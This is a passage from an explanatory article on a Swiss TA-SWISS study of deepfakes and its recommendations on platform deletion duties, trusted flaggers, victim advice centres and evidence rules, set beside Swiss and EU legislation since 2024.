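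The study recommends that platforms work with fact-checkers, introduce similar procedures and stop users from uploading deleted deepfakes again, without waiting for the law to require it.

The Swiss state should also recognise, and perhaps fund, trusted flaggers, organisations whose reports platforms would then have to prioritise. Recognition would speed up clear cases. The Federal Office of Police already had trusted flagger status at YouTube, but a police force should not be the only body whose reports get priority, since some reports will concern criticism of the state.

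The study also recommends that the federal government and the cantons give advice centres for victims of cybercrime enough staff and money. This is among its best proposals, because it would help the woman in the example with nearly every step she has to take and poses hardly any risk to free expression. The centres would be most useful for offences such as defamation, which the authorities do not pursue on their own initiative. The Istanbul Convention on violence against women already obliges Switzerland to support victims of digital violence.

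The proposal on digital evidence covers deepfake software that police could use to reconstruct a crime or let a court walk through a virtual crime scene. Such a reconstruction may look objective even though the prosecution alone made it. The study therefore recommends rules that preserve the right of defendants and victims to take part and offer their own evidence. It finds less need for new rules on forged evidence. In a civil case, a party that relies on a video has to prove it genuine only if the opponent gives sufficient reasons for doubt (Article 178 of the Civil Procedure Code), so merely calling it a deepfake should not be enough.

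Finally, Switzerland should support international rules on disinformation and cybercrime, possibly at the United Nations. The TA-SWISS study acknowledges that this will be difficult. States that run disinformation campaigns have little reason to agree to effective limits, so international efforts are no substitute for domestic measures.

### How quickly should platforms delete?

The duty to delete on reasonable suspicion is the most contentious of these proposals. A platform that risks a penalty for leaving a video online, but none for removing it, has an incentive to delete too much. According to the study's legal chapter, platforms should delete only obviously illegal content. "Reasonable suspicion" is a lower threshold, and the recommendations do not explain the change. TA-SWISS's short version leaves out the condition about suspicion and calls on authorities to "force large online platforms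 to delete deepfakes that harm individuals", though it also recommends that advice centres help people whose content a platform has deleted without justification.

A low threshold for removal makes sense for sexual images. If a woman is recognisable in a pornographic video and reports that she did not consent to it, the platform need not find out whether it is a deepfake, because publishing a genuine private recording would also violate her rights. Leaving the video online would harm her severely, and the public loses little if the platform removes it by mistake.

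Political videos are harder to judge. A politician could report a genuine but embarrassing recording as a deepfake, and the platform would have no reliable detector to check the claim. Judging satire also requires context. Here it would be better to require deletion only in clear cases, with human review and a quick appeal. Platforms could put a visible warning on the rest while they examine it. The study proposes safeguards that fit this approach, but it does not distinguish between the two kinds of content.

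Blocking repeat uploads raises a similar problem, because Swiss lawyers generally regard a duty to prevent all illegal uploads as unlawful advance censorship. A duty to block one video that the platform has already found illegal is much narrower, and Article 39d of the Copyright Act already imposes a similar duty on certain platforms. A film company can therefore insist that its film stay offline, but the victim of a sexual deepfake has no equally explicit right. Extending the duty to protect such victims would be a modest step, as long as news reports about the video remain possible.

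### Legislation since 2024

The Federal Council had ordered a bill on platforms before the study appeared, so similarities between the two are not evidence that the study influenced the bill. The draft was due by the end of March 2024, but the government did not open the public consultation until 29 October 2025. The proposed Federal Act on Communication Platforms and Search Engines would apply to the largest services. They would have to let users report certain kinds of suspected illegal content, give reasons when they remove content or block an account, offer a complaints procedure, and name a legal representative in Switzerland. These duties cover a good part of the study's list. The consultation ran until February 2026. The bill then needs the approval of both chambers of parliament and could face a referendum, so victims cannot expect quick relief from it.

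Switzerland also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in March 2025. The convention requires states to ensure adequate transparency, including ways to identify AI-generated content, but leaves the details to national law. The Federal Council planned to finish a draft for implementing the convention by the end of 2026.

The EU has gone further. Karaboga and colleagues criticised the original proposal for its AI Act because it placed the labelling duty only on users of deepfake software, not on its makers. The final Act of 2024 covers both. Under Article 50, providers of generators must mark their output in a machine-readable form, and those who use AI to produce a deepfake must disclose this. Artistic and satirical works need only a discreet notice, and purely private use is exempt. The Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission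 proposed giving providers of generators already on the market more time to meet the marking duty.

Labels will mostly come from people who do not intend to deceive anyone, so the study's question about how authorities will find unlabelled deepfakes is still a good one. A separate EU directive from 2024 is more important for victims of sexual deepfakes. It requires member states to criminalise, by June 2027, the publication of such images without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm. The directive does not bind Switzerland, but it offers a model for the explicit offence that Swiss law lacks.
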